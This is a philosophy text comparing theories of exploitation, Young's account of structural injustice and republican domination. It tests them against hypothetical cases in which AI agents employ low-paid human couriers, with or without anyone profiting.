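- Non-agential exploitation involves groups that can't act as one, because their members have no common organisation or plan.
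- Structural exploitation occurs when a social structure is itself exploitative.

Ferguson and Vrousalis (2019), in *Exploitation and the social economy*, report two of Wollner's reasons for wanting these categories. The categories help us assign responsibility and find remedies, and they fit what people are resisting when they protest against exploitation. The second reason is fairly persuasive, because someone who marches against the gig economy may have no complaint about any particular manager.

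Non-agential exploitation is harder to picture. In *On Trade Justice*, Wollner and Mathias Risse imagine a strong swimmer who offers to save a drowning man if he gives a kidney to a third person, who is paralysed and needs one. The swimmer has power over the drowning man but gains nothing, and the patient who gains has no such power. Risse and Wollner conclude that the two of them together exploit the drowning man. Katla Hedinsdóttir has objected that they haven't shown this to be more than exploitation by individuals, and it does seem natural to say that the swimmer exploits the man for the patient's sake. On both views, the patient benefits. If the swimmer demanded the kidney and threw it into the sea, nobody would benefit, and there would be no patient with whom the swimmer could form an exploiting group.

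Risse and Wollner define exploitation in general as unfairness through power. People are exploited when a powerful agent, group or structure imposes the terms on which they cooperate with others, and the resulting division of benefits is unfair to them. A structure can do this by creating incentives that give some people reason to exploit and others reason to put up with it. The definition clearly doesn't require an individual exploiter. It doesn't mention a beneficiary either, but whether it requires one depends on what makes a division unfair.

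For trade, Risse and Wollner's standard is reciprocity: what people get out of cooperating should reflect what they contribute and what it costs them. The philosopher Andreas Cassee reconstructs this as a formula for two parties:

(b₁ − c₁) / p₁ = (b₂ − c₂) / p₂

Here b is the benefit a party receives, c is the cost it bears, and p is its contribution. Parties that contribute equally should receive equal net benefits.

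Suppose the couriers and the agent contribute equally. In OWNED, a courier's net benefit is 2 dollars an hour, which is her wage minus the 4 dollars she would have accepted, and the owner's is 10. Reciprocity therefore requires an even split, which means a wage of 10 dollars. In WASTE, the courier's net benefit is still 2 dollars, but the agent's is 0. If we compare only the two sides, the courier benefits too much.

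To avoid this result, we could compare the courier's 2 dollars with the 12 dollars of surplus her work created. She is then 4 dollars short of half, no matter who gets the rest. Or we could use a standard without a comparison, such as a living wage. Risse and Wollner's general definition allows either, since it requires only some standard of fairness. Their own standard for trade is that cooperators' claims should be satisfied in proportion to one another. Under that standard, exploitation seems to require someone who does better than the exploited party.

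Cassee's main criticism concerns what each party gives up by cooperating. Suppose two parties contribute equally and produce 8 units together, when each could have made 1 unit alone. Reciprocity gives them 4 each, a net benefit of 3. Now suppose one party receives a rival offer worth 3 units. That party now gives up 3 by cooperating, so reciprocity gives it 5 and the other party 3, a net benefit of 2 each. The party with the rival offer gets a larger share because the other has no such offer.

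Reciprocity is especially awkward in the couriers' case because it implies that more desperate couriers are owed less. Their next best option is worth 4 dollars an hour, so reciprocity requires a wage of 10. If that option were worth 8, reciprocity would require a wage of 12.

Risse and Wollner could ignore forgone opportunities and count only direct costs, but Cassee argues that this also gives awkward results, because people can often replace one with the other. For example, one courier might pay a babysitter while another's partner gives up a paid shift to watch the children. Only the babysitter's fee would count. Cassee suggests working out the fair division as if both parties had equally good alternatives. But then we would have to judge the wider distribution of wealth and opportunity before we could tell whether a deal is exploitative, and Risse and Wollner wanted to keep those two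 judgments separate.

### Servitude for gain

Vrousalis thinks that exploitation is a form of domination and that theories like Roemer's miss what is wrong with it. He calls it "a dividend of servitude", a benefit that the powerful extract by turning vulnerable people into their servants. In a new version of his pit case, two people find B at the bottom. One offers to pull B out in return for a lifetime of work at 2 dollars a day, and the other offers 1 dollar a day. B can choose between masters and takes the better offer, but still has to serve one of them because of the power that person holds.

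According to Vrousalis, the wrong lies in the reason B is made to act on. B works for the rescuer only because the rescuer controls the way out. A good doctor also has power over a patient, but the patient takes the medicine because it works. Getting B to act because of the rescuer's control is domination, and it becomes exploitation when B's work enriches the rescuer.

For Vrousalis, a dominator who gains nothing isn't an exploiter. A robber who puts a gun to a walker's head, then changes his mind and lowers it, has dominated the walker without exploiting him. Vrousalis reaches the same verdict about Roemer's servant, because the labour flows in the wrong direction for exploitation. His position is easier to accept than Roemer's in cases where the proceeds go to waste, because the victim still has a serious complaint even if he hasn't been exploited.

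Vrousalis is less clear about what kind of gain exploitation requires. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), he gives a general definition on which A uses B's vulnerability to extract a net benefit, meaning a rise in A's overall well-being. His definition of economic exploitation requires only that A use B's economic vulnerability to appropriate B's labour or its fruits. If B makes 10 widgets and A takes 6, A has appropriated them, whatever A does with them. The agent in WASTE appropriates 10 dollars an hour and has no well-being to raise. But Vrousalis presents the economic definition as a narrower version of the general one, so he presumably means it to require a benefit too.

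Vrousalis doesn't require the exploiter to know the victim's circumstances. In one of his examples, a hungry man has to sell his only valuable possession, a coat, and the buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little. Vrousalis counts this as exploitation. An AI agent's ignorance of its couriers' lives would therefore not by itself prevent it from being an exploiter under his definition.

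### Treating the background as given

All these theorists think background conditions, such as who owns the machines or who has other options, matter. But Zwolinski (2011), in *Structural Exploitation*, thinks they matter "fairly little" for deciding whether a sweatshop exploits its workers. He accepts that unjust institutions may be the reason the workers are poor, but argues that this injustice typically doesn't make the sweatshop an exploiter or give it any special responsibility or fault.

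Zwolinski considers an analogy between opening a sweatshop in a country with unjust institutions and paying a prostitute whose pimp coerces her. If nobody paid, the pimp would have no reason to coerce her, so each customer is partly responsible for the coercion. But the coercion has already happened, and she may want customers because the pimp will treat her worse without them. The sweatshop owner may be in a similar position to the customer, but the case for staying away is weaker if the owner's absence would do nothing to improve the institutions.

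This view makes MARKET look fairly innocent. Each agent finds the couriers already short of options, offers them something better than nothing, and makes no profit from it.

*Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for defining exploitation too narrowly, and works towards an account of systemic exploitation. In *Rethinking Micro-level Exploitation*, Gray (2020) likewise argues that we should look for a structural theory, at least for employment. Gray thinks theories about single transactions share commitments that don't fit with taking exploitation seriously as a moral wrong.

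The most detailed criticism is about method. In *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, Wenner and Gray (2026) use "static non-ideal theory" for the approach of acknowledging that the world is unjust, treating the injustice as fixed, and asking how people should behave in the meantime. They cite Zwolinski as an example, quoting an earlier article in which he treats sweatshops as "a somewhat isolated moral phenomenon" and holds most other conditions constant.

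Wenner and Gray object that large firms help to keep workers' options bad. They call this stage setting. In their simplest example, A steals something that B needs and then offers to sell B some of it at the market price. B is better off buying than not buying, but the sale is still unfair. Their real cases are less direct. When China proposed stronger protections for workers, American business groups warned that the reforms would be too expensive and would damage foreign investment, and the final law was weaker. A firm that helps to hold down labour standards may point out that its wages beat the alternatives, but it is partly responsible for how bad those alternatives are.

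They also describe a loop in which workers in a weak position accept bad terms, which leave them weak in the next round, while the firm can use its profits to keep them weak. A philosopher who takes the workers' options as given will miss this, and may unintentionally defend the arrangement.

Their argument applies to some ownerless agents but not all. Stage setting doesn't require a human to profit. The agent in OWNERLESS could spend part of its 10 dollars on lobbying the town council to keep out a rival employer, which would help create the shortage it benefits from. The agent in WASTE can't do this because it can't reach the money. In MARKET, each agent is more like Wenner and Gray's tow-truck driver, who didn't cause the breakdown. The loop could continue anyway, since couriers on 6 dollars an hour can't save enough to move away.

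### Competition

The philosopher Hannes Kuch offers an explanation of how a market can produce exploitation even if most people in it would rather behave well. On the account that Kuch, in *The market, competition, and structural exploitation*, gives, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms compete for a limited number of buyers, so one firm's success is another's loss.
2. A firm that keeps losing goes under, and its owners and staff may lose their livelihoods.
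3. Sooner or later a desperate firm cuts costs by taking unfair advantage of someone.
4. Its rivals now have higher costs than it does, and have to follow or risk going under.

Kuch contrasts this with bribery among doctors. One doctor who takes bribes doesn't pressure the others to take them, but a firm that cheats its workers does pressure its rivals to cheat theirs. Kuch borrows Max Weber's phrase "masterless slavery" for the result of this pressure.

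Economists usually reply that competition ends exploitation. If a firm is making an unfair profit, others will enter the market and undercut it until the profit is gone. MARKET shows how competition can eliminate the agents' profit without helping the couriers, since that profit goes to the buyers instead. Kuch argues more generally that even in a perfectly competitive market, what people receive would not depend on what they need or deserve.

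The gains can also disappear altogether. Kuch describes firms that lower their safety standards one after another to save money. Once all have done so, none has an advantage, and their workers are in more danger than before. The first firm to cut its standards presumably gained for a while, and buyers might still gain from lower prices, but among the firms this is close to exploitation with no lasting beneficiary.

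In Kuch's account, firms and people still do the exploiting, even if competition pushes them into it. Kuch counts exploitation as structural only if it is frequent and significant, if we can trace it to the institution's rules and mechanisms, and if we can assume that the people involved brought some moral commitments with them. The last condition is meant to show that the market is at fault, and not just the greed of those who enter it. It fits human shopkeepers well, but an AI agent built to underbid everyone else may never have had any commitments for competition to wear down. In that case, the fault seems to lie partly with the agent's design.

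### MARKET and WASTE

The table shows how these theories apply to the two cases. "Living wage" stands for any standard of fairness that doesn't compare the couriers with anyone else, and 6 dollars an hour is assumed to fall below it.

| Theory | What can exploit | Must someone gain? | MARKET | WASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal exchange of labour | A person, group or class | Yes | Only if the AI buyers can receive labour in the relevant sense | No |
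| Withdrawal test | A group that would lose from an equal split | Yes | Only if the AI buyers can be worse off | No |
| Unfairness through power, judged by reciprocity | An agent, group or structure | Yes | Only if the AI buyers can benefit | No |
| Unfairness through power, judged by a living wage | An agent, group or structure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Competitive pressure | Firms under pressure from rivals | Not in the long run | Doubtful, if the agents never had moral commitments | No, because there are no rivals |
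| Servitude for gain | A person or group that dominates | Yes | Only if an AI system can dominate and benefit | No, though there may be domination |

In WASTE, the customers receive the couriers' labour but pay the ordinary price for it, so they aren't getting anything for free. The money in the account could buy several hours of other people's labour for every shift, but nobody will ever use it. Theories that require a recipient therefore imply that the couriers are not exploited, though they would imply the opposite if just one person had the password.

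MARKET is less clear, because the buyers keep the 10 dollars. If the buyers were human, most of these theories could identify a group that gains from the low wage, even though no buyer sets it. With AI buyers, the same theories depend on whether a machine's savings can count as a benefit. Only a standard like the living wage avoids that question, and someone who adopts it may have to explain why the couriers are exploited and not simply poor. Risse and Wollner's best answer is probably that power produced the low wage, whereas a drought can leave people with too little to live on without setting the terms on which they work for others.

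The two cases also need different remedies. If the couriers in WASTE took over the agent's business, they could keep the full 16 dollars an hour. If the couriers in MARKET took over one agent's business, they would earn the same wage as before, because the other agents would underbid them if they sold deliveries for more than about 6 dollars.

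## Iris Marion Young on structural injustice and who gains from it

In MARKET, no agent breaks a rule or makes a profit, yet the couriers earn 6 dollars an hour. Young developed her theory for similar human cases. Readers often take from her the idea that harm can occur without a wrongdoer. Such harm can still benefit many people, and Young wrote about them too, but her accounts in 1990, 2003 and her last book are not entirely consistent.

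### Sandy

The main example in Young's 2003 lecture is Sandy, a white single mother of two in an American city. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to leave. At first she isn't sorry. The building is falling apart, she thinks the rent is too high, and she spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from a suburban mall, where she works as a sales clerk. She decides to look for a flat closer to work. Then:

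1. Most of the homes near the mall turn out to be single-family houses, and the few flats are very expensive.
2. The suburban flats she could afford are mostly on the other side of the city. In the city itself, she can afford few decent flats in areas where her children would be safe. The bus journey would be long from any of these places, so she puts her savings into a car.
3. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years.
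4. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The children will share the bedroom, and she will sleep on a fold-out bed in the living room.
5. The landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. Her savings went on the car, so she can't take the flat, and she may soon be homeless.

It is hard to find anyone to blame for Sandy's situation. An agent at the flat-finding service goes out of his way to arrange viewings. The subsidy office has a queue. The new landlord asks for a typical deposit, which covers possible damage by new tenants (Herrmann 2026, *Liability, commitment and moral responsibility*). Young considers blaming the old landlord, who could have kept the building or helped Sandy find another home, but she replies that under current norms, landlords aren't expected to do either. Expecting it would itself be a structural change, because it would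 give owners more influence over who lives where. Other people contribute indirectly, such as young professionals whose wish to live in the city centre gives investors a reason to pay for condominiums.

The old landlord may not be entirely innocent. Young describes his building as poorly maintained, and later in the lecture she writes that landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame and punishment. But his neglect doesn't make Sandy homeless, since a landlord with a well-maintained building could have sold it to the same developer.

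Young also calls Sandy's situation an injustice, rather than mere bad luck like being struck by lightning, because its causes are social. A city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housing will predictably have too few decent homes that people like Sandy can afford.

### The second half of the definition

Young's 2003 definition doesn't mention anyone who gains. She gives a longer one in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff discusses in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection. Under the longer definition, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of being dominated, or of lacking the means to develop and use their capacities, while the same processes enable other people to dominate or give them a wide range of opportunities to develop and use their own.

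Some commentators, including Barry and Ferracioli (2013) in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, quote only the first half. Leaving out the second half would be harmless if it only described what usually happens. But if it were part of the concept, the omission would matter, because a harm that left nobody else well placed would not be a structural injustice.

There is evidence for both readings. In 2003 Young wrote that structural injustices "usually" produce people with relative privileges as well as victims, which sounds like a description of typical cases. But McKeown, in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, quotes a passage from the 2011 book in which Young says the housing market produces structural injustice because some people face unfair constraints and the threat of deprivation "while others derive significant benefits". Here the benefits look like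 part of the reason for calling it an injustice.

We probably shouldn't put much weight on the exact wording. Young died in 2006 and left the book unfinished. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews noticed that the published text mentions the 2008 financial collapse, so somebody else must have edited at least part of it.

Wolff prefers to read the definition as a sufficient condition, which leaves room for structural injustices that don't fit it. He accepts that there may be no domination without a dominator, at least in the standard case, but he doesn't think one person's deprivation always comes with another's advantage. He gives two reasons. First, if every loss came with a gain, structural injustice would be zero-sum, and Young would be ignoring processes that are bad for people collectively. Second, anyone who had benefited from Sandy's deprivation would obviously owe her compensation,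 and there would be no puzzle about who is responsible.

The second reason seems hasty. Thousands of home buyers may each have slightly better options because of the market that priced Sandy out, and none of them could work out what they owe her. The first reason is better, and a variation on Sandy's story supports it. If the condominium boom collapsed, the developer went bankrupt and the new flats stood empty, Sandy would still be homeless. It would be odd if her complaint weakened because the investors had lost their money. Roemer's test for exploitation has a similar problem, since an arrangement can stop counting as exploitative when the owners' share is destroyed.

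Still, the second half of Young's definition may matter. Wolff describes people who heat their homes with fallen wood and pollute the air they all breathe, and he offers this as a possible case of structural harm without injustice. One explanation is that everybody loses in the same way, so nobody can complain that others escaped. Perhaps a harm is a structural injustice only if some people escape it. But escaping a harm is different from gaining by it. A surgeon in Sandy's city has wide opportunities in the same housing market, and she might lose nothing if Sandy found a flat. She fits the second half of the definition without profiting from Sandy's homelessness.

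### The five faces of oppression

In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), a reprint of a chapter from her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, Young extends the word "oppression" from its traditional meaning, the tyranny of a ruling group, to disadvantages that come from the everyday practices of a well-intentioned society. She says that, in the most general sense, all oppressed people are inhibited in developing and using their capacities and in expressing their needs, thoughts and feelings. She doubts that any more specific definition could cover every oppressed group, so she describes five conditions and counts a group as oppressed if it suffers from at least one of them.

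Young writes that an oppressed group "need not have a correlate oppressing group", but adds on the same page that for every oppressed group there is another group that is privileged in relation to it. Her descriptions of the five conditions imply different things about who else has to exist for each one to occur.

| Face | What it involves | Who else must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | A steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to benefit another | A group that benefits |
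| Marginalisation | The system of labour cannot or will not use a group of people | Nobody who gains from excluding them |
| Powerlessness | People take orders, rarely give them, and have little chance to develop skills | A source of orders, which need not gain |
| Cultural imperialism | One group's experience and culture becomes the norm for everyone | A dominant group, whether or not it profits |
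| Violence | Members of a group know that others may attack them because they belong to it | Attackers, who may gain nothing |

Exploitation is the only one of the five that Young describes as benefiting another group. She adapts the idea from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who reconstructed Marx's theory in moral terms. For Macpherson, capitalism is unjust because some people use their capacities under other people's control and for other people's purposes and benefit. The workers' powers shrink by more than the capitalists' grow, because workers also suffer deprivation and lose control over their work. Young therefore recognises a loss from which nobody gains, but she doesn't count that loss alone as exploitation.

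A privileged group can gain from exploitation without receiving money. Young argues that women's work gives men emotional care, sexual satisfaction, status and time for other activities. She also tentatively suggests that menial work can be a racial form of exploitation, in which Black and Latino porters and chambermaids raise the status of the people they serve. Redistributing money would not end exploitation in her sense, because the same institutions would keep transferring labour and energy from one group to the other.

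Young's examples of marginalisation include people who lose their jobs and can't find new ones, and old people whom society no longer uses. Even old people with enough money to live comfortably can be oppressed, because they suffer from boredom, uselessness and a lack of self-respect. It is hard to think of anyone who gains from their boredom. People with jobs are privileged only in the sense that they are better placed.

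Powerlessness is a less clear case. Young describes it largely by contrast with professionals, who have more authority, more independence at work and more respect. A world without professionals would not fit her description well. But she doesn't claim that professionals gain these things because other workers lack them. She defines the powerless as those who are subject to others' power but exercise none themselves.

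Young's general claim about privilege is thus weaker than it sounds. She moves quickly from groups that benefit from oppression to groups that are privileged in relation to the oppressed, as if the two were the same, though elsewhere in the chapter she distinguishes them. She writes that the American labour market reserves many of the better jobs for white people, but takes no position on whether the extra exploitation of Black and Latino workers benefits white people as a group or only capitalists. She also derived the five faces from groups that American social movements called oppressed, such as women, Black people and the disabled. The finding that each of these groups has a privileged counterpart is good evidence about the United States, but weaker evidence that oppression must have this form everywhere.

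### Domination as a lack of say

Young treats oppression and domination as the two main forms of injustice. In her 1990 book she defines domination as institutional conditions that inhibit or prevent people from helping to determine their actions or the conditions of their actions. This definition doesn't mention a dominator or anyone who gains. On the usual republican view, by contrast, only agents can dominate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

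In her next sentence, Young brings other people back into the account. She says that people live within structures of domination if other persons or groups can determine the conditions of their action without reciprocation, either directly or through the structural consequences of what those others do. These others may be like the home buyers in Sandy's city, who affect her options without knowing that she exists, and Young doesn't require them to gain. She also writes "if" and not "only if", so she doesn't rule out domination in which no person or group determines those conditions.

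Power can be spread across many people even when one person seems to hold it. McKeown notes that Young borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, in which a judge has power over a defendant only because prison wardens, parole officers, record-keepers and others do their jobs. Neither the judge nor the record-keepers have to gain anything from the sentence.

The main difficulty with Young's definition of domination is its breadth. Most employees have little say over their hours or how their work is organised, so they are dominated to some degree. Young would probably agree. In *Five Faces of Oppression* she complains that most workplaces are undemocratic and that most people don't regularly take part in decisions that affect the conditions of their lives. But then we learn little about what is especially bad about someone's job by calling them dominated in her sense.

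### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

McKeown thinks Young paid too little attention to powerful people and institutions. She divides structural injustice into three kinds:

- It is pure when nobody intends it, nobody could have foreseen it, and no agent has the capacity to remedy it without wholesale social change.
- It is avoidable when the outcome is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but fail to.
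- It is deliberate when powerful agents could remedy it but keep it going because they benefit from it.

Sandy's case counts as avoidable under this division, although it seemed to have no culprit. McKeown points out that landlords gain from high rents, though not from homelessness, and could charge less. Governments could do more. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who reports that 90 percent of landlords in American housing courts have a lawyer, while 90 percent of tenants don't. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 percent of its cases.

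In *State-Mediated Structural Injustice*, on the Blog of the APA, the labour lawyer Virginia Mantouvalou similarly emphasises the state's role. Her example is Toni, a care worker whose agency gives her irregular hours and doesn't pay for travel between jobs. Toni leaves to look for something better, but the benefits office will cut off her support unless she applies for suitable jobs, including agency jobs like the one she left. No employer or official breaks the law, yet legal rules push her back into work that barely covers her rent.

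McKeown's standard example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, which she thinks multinational clothing firms maintain through lobbying and weak industry standards. Deliberate injustice has beneficiaries by definition, but avoidable injustice may have none, since people can fail to fix a problem out of indifference.

Pure structural injustice is the kind most relevant to harms without a beneficiary, but McKeown describes it in two ways. She first uses "pure" for the injustice in Young's passage on housing, from which others benefit significantly. Her final definition doesn't mention benefits. Her one possible example is climate change, and she doubts whether there are any truly pure cases. Firms and states have benefited from extracting and burning fossil fuels, however, and it is a stretch to call climate change unforeseeable.

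Suppose all the farmers in a valley switch to a new seed because the old one is no longer on sale. The new seed costs the same and yields the same. Years later, its pollen turns out to make people ill in one poor village downwind, and by then the plant has spread too far for anyone to stop the harm. Nobody could have foreseen the illness, and the farmers gained nothing from it or from the switch. This case has all the structural features of McKeown's pure structural injustice, but no beneficiary. Whether it is an *injustice* depends on what makes a structural harm unjust, and Bufacchi complains that McKeown leaves "injustice" undefined. Wolff would probably call it one, because the harm falls on people who were already disadvantaged.

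### "Someone else would have done it anyway"

Barry and Ferracioli object that Young lets ordinary participants off too easily. Young thinks a person should be held liable for a harm only if it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, had that person acted differently. No single home buyer makes such a difference to Sandy. But Barry and Ferracioli point out that lawyers and legal theorists widely reject this test. If Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the two fires join, both are liable, even though the house would have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire.

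If Barry and Ferracioli's objection is right, no agent in MARKET can be defended just by pointing out that another agent would hire the couriers at 6 dollars an hour if it didn't.

One reply is Jude Browne's argument, in the same collection as McKeown's chapter, that structural injustice is untraceable and that this could be its defining feature. Nobody can work out which purchases, loans and planning decisions put a particular flat out of Sandy's reach, whereas we know which two fires reached Tony's house. Browne accepts that a bad policy or a nasty landlord may contribute to Sandy's situation, but she doesn't think they fully explain it.

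Another reply is that contributing to a harm isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, imagines homeowners who rent out their basement at the market rate, which Sandy can't afford. They have never heard of her and don't want her to be homeless. Lighting a fire next to someone's house is wrong even if the house survives, but renting out a basement isn't normally wrong. So the homeowners may contribute to the harm, as Barry and Ferracioli argue, without being to blame for it. The reply works less well for a government that knows about the housing shortage and has the money to reduce it.

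### The couriers and Young's social groups

Young treats exploitation as a relation between social groups. In her sense, a social group differs from at least one other group in its culture, practices or way of life, and its members have an affinity with one another and usually a sense of shared identity. She distinguishes social groups from aggregates, such as people who drive the same make of car, and from associations, such as companies and clubs, which people set up and join for a purpose.

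The couriers can count as a social group, since Young includes working-class people in her list of the oppressed. In OWNED, the 10 dollars an hour goes from people who work to someone who lives by owning. One owner isn't a group, but the payment is a small part of the transfer between classes that Young has in mind.

AI agents are much harder to fit into Young's concept of a social group. Agents that run on the same software are an aggregate, like the drivers, and agents that sign contracts to form a company are an association. Young allows that outsiders can create a group by labelling people, and mentions assimilated Jews in Vichy France, who had no specifically Jewish identity until others marked them out. But they then came to understand themselves as a group. AI agents would presumably need something similar, such as a shared history that shapes how they see themselves. They would also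 have to be able to benefit, or nothing they received would fit Young's description of exploitation.

Young's other concepts are easier to apply. The couriers are powerless in her sense, because they take orders about their shifts, give none, and have little chance to develop skills. It shouldn't matter that the orders come from software, because Young follows Michel Foucault in looking beyond the model of a ruler and a subject, and holds that ordinary practices such as administration can produce power. The couriers are also dominated in her sense, because the town's labour market gives them no say in the conditions of their work.

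| | Exploitation | Powerlessness | Domination | Structural injustice, if others must be well placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWNED | Yes, as part of a transfer between classes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OWNERLESS | Only if AI agents are a social group and can benefit | Yes | Yes | Only if the same economy leaves others well placed |
| MARKET | Only if the AI buyers are a social group and can benefit | Yes | Yes | Only if the same economy leaves others well placed |
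| WASTE | No, because the money benefits nobody | Yes | Yes | Only if the same economy leaves others well placed |

The exploitation column tracks where the 10 dollars goes, but exploitation in Young's sense isn't only about money. If the customers are human, they are served on demand by people who can find no other work. Suppose nearly all the couriers belong to one racial group and nearly all the customers to another. Young could then count the deliveries as menial labour that raises the customers' status. Even WASTE would then be a case of exploitation, with the customers as the privileged group. This isn't possible in MARKET, where the buyers are AI agents.

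The last column depends on how much of the economy we include. The shortage of jobs that traps the couriers probably leaves someone else in the region with good options, such as a doctor or a landlord, which would satisfy the second half of Young's definition in all four variants. But if every human in the region were a courier on 6 dollars an hour, Young's definition, read strictly, would imply that they suffer no structural injustice, unless the AI agents count as the well-placed others.

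## Domination by an agent, with or without profit

Republicans agree with Young that no one has to gain from domination, but unlike her, they think it requires a dominator. Whether the couriers are dominated therefore depends heavily on who can cut their shifts, regardless of who gets the 10 dollars.

### The kindly master

Suppose a man inherits a slave who is a carpenter. He lets the carpenter live where he likes, choose his own jobs and keep everything he earns. The master never interferes, though the law would let him whip or sell the carpenter at any time. If freedom is just the absence of interference, the carpenter has plenty of freedom. Some people find this conclusion deeply counterintuitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism notes. Republicans reply that the carpenter is unfree because everything he does depends on his master's permission.

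A nineteenth-century wife was likewise under her husband's legal power whether or not he benefited from it. Lovett and Pettit (2019) point out in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that not every husband benefited overall from this power, and that some were ambivalent about having it.

Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares his view with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. Hobbes thought a choice is unfree only if something prevents you from doing what you want. Berlin thought only other agents can make a choice unfree. He compared options to doors, and thought a free person needs all of them open, including those she doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close a door at will. The table applies the three views to a traveller choosing between roads.

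| | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landslide blocks the road she wants to take | Unfree | Not unfree | Unable to take it, but not dominated |
| A guard blocks a road she doesn't want to take | Free | Unfree | Unfree, if she has no control over the guard |
| A guard lets her through but could stop her at will | Free | Free | Unfree |

The guard who lets the traveller through has the same sort of power as the kindly master. Pettit calls it standby control.

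One argument for Pettit's view extends one of Berlin's. Berlin argued that if Hobbes were right, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Freedom can't be that easy to get, so a free choice has to stay open even if the chooser's preferences change. It would be just as odd if the carpenter could become free by flattering his master and keeping him in a good mood. So the choice also has to stay open if the *master's* preferences change, which is the robustness requirement.

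Some critics think domination is only a matter of risk. Jeremy Waldron, whom Gädeke quotes, holds that what matters is the prospect of interference, and that talk about capacities is a way of working out how probable it is. Suppose the slave's master has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning violent this year, while a free carpenter has a one-in-fifty chance of being attacked by a stranger. If only the risk of violence matters, the slave is better off.

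In his 2026 paper, Pettit replies that there are two grounds for concern, the probability of interference and being under someone's actual power. The second remains a concern however unlikely the power is to be used. It seems strange to think that the slave's only problem is the one-in-a-thousand risk of interference, but anyone who does think so will probably not find the rest of the theory convincing.

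### Interference on someone else's terms

A power to interfere isn't dominating if the person it affects controls it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) recounts Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. When she refuses to hand it over at once, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms. If she instead makes him wait because she has decided it is good for him, she dominates him, even though he waits just as long.

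The control has to come from outside the powerful party. A master might believe that whipping is wrong and still do it, out of weakness or malice, so his conscience doesn't make the carpenter free. Simpson notes that Pettit makes an exception for internal obstacles that disable a person, such as a phobia. This exception could matter for software. A dispatch program that cannot dismiss couriers is more like someone with a phobia, while one that can dismiss them but has learned to do so sparingly is more like a master with a conscience.

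Nobody can have complete protection against everyone else. Pettit uses the "eyeball test", under which people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Law provides most of this protection, but the prospect of being shunned by his neighbours can also be enough to restrain a rich man.

### Weather, illness and the unnoticed gun

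A flood can take away more of a person's options than a bad employer can. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the weather dominates us only metaphorically, because complaints of domination are complaints against other people. A farmer whose house survives a flood doesn't live there by the river's permission, and she can't anger the river or win it over.

Republicans think that floods and illnesses matter. On Pettit's view, someone who can't walk because of an illness isn't a candidate for freedom in choosing where to walk, since the question of freedom arises only for people who are able to choose. Illness can also expose her to domination, for example by a carer who decides whether she goes out.

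A dominator must be an agent, and Pettit also requires the agent to be aware of its power. Gädeke illustrates this with a visitor to a park who has a gun in his bag but doesn't know it. He can't decide to use the gun, so he doesn't dominate anyone. A villain likewise doesn't dominate a potential victim he hasn't noticed, even if she escapes his notice only by carefully hiding. In Pettit's terms, such people have a material power of interfering but not yet a power of interference.

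A person can be under someone's power without knowing it. Pettit says that if she finds out only afterwards that another person could have interfered with her basic liberties, she learns that she was less free at the time than she thought.

The awareness condition has some awkward results. A landlord might have the power to evict his tenant without notice under a lease clause he has never read. The tenant has read it, and she avoids complaining about the heating in case a complaint leads him to check the lease. She behaves just as a dominated tenant would, but by Pettit's account the landlord doesn't dominate her yet. Pettit accepts that such powers are likely to come to light, and would say that she faces probable rather than actual domination. This position is consistent, but the distinction may matter little to the tenant.

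### The coalition problem

Companies and states can dominate people, so republicans have to accept that groups can dominate. But for almost anything a person might do, some group of other people could stop her if they acted together. Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem. If the mere possibility of such a group counts as domination, then everyone is always dominated and complaining about domination is pointless.

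According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christian List and Pettit hold that a group dominates only if it is a group agent. The students in a lecture hall could easily drive out the professor if they all chose to, but they are normally just a collection of individuals with no shared plan. That would change if they had agreed to drive the professor out after the next surprise quiz.

Simpson objects that republicans can't require this much organisation, because of what they believe about the state. His argument runs:

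1. A state dominates its citizens unless they have the power to resist it together.
2. The citizens aren't a group agent, because they have no way of settling on consistent judgments or choosing who speaks for them.
3. So people can have a power together without being a group agent. Strangers on a beach, for example, can save a swimmer by forming a human chain, and they have this power before anyone has linked arms.
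4. But if citizens have the power to resist the state in this way, they also have the power to attack any one of their number.
5. So either the state dominates everyone or the people do.

Simpson also imagines a slave with three kind masters. Any two of them together could overpower him, but none could do it alone. If one kind master is enough for domination, it is hard to see why three who would have to cooperate are not. The slave still depends on their goodwill and still has reason to flatter them.

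Lovett and Pettit accept that people who are not organised as a group agent can have powers together, but they reject step 4 because wanting to do something together isn't enough to be able to do it. Suppose a woman jogs along the same path every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Even if two of them want to, neither knows that the other does, and asking is risky. They also have no obvious time or place to meet. To have the power to attack her, they would each need to know what the other wants, know that the other knows this too, and have a plan that is obvious to both. Random neighbours don't meet these conditions, but citizens of a healthy democracy may. If the government abuses its power, a protester can expect others to join in, and everyone knows this.

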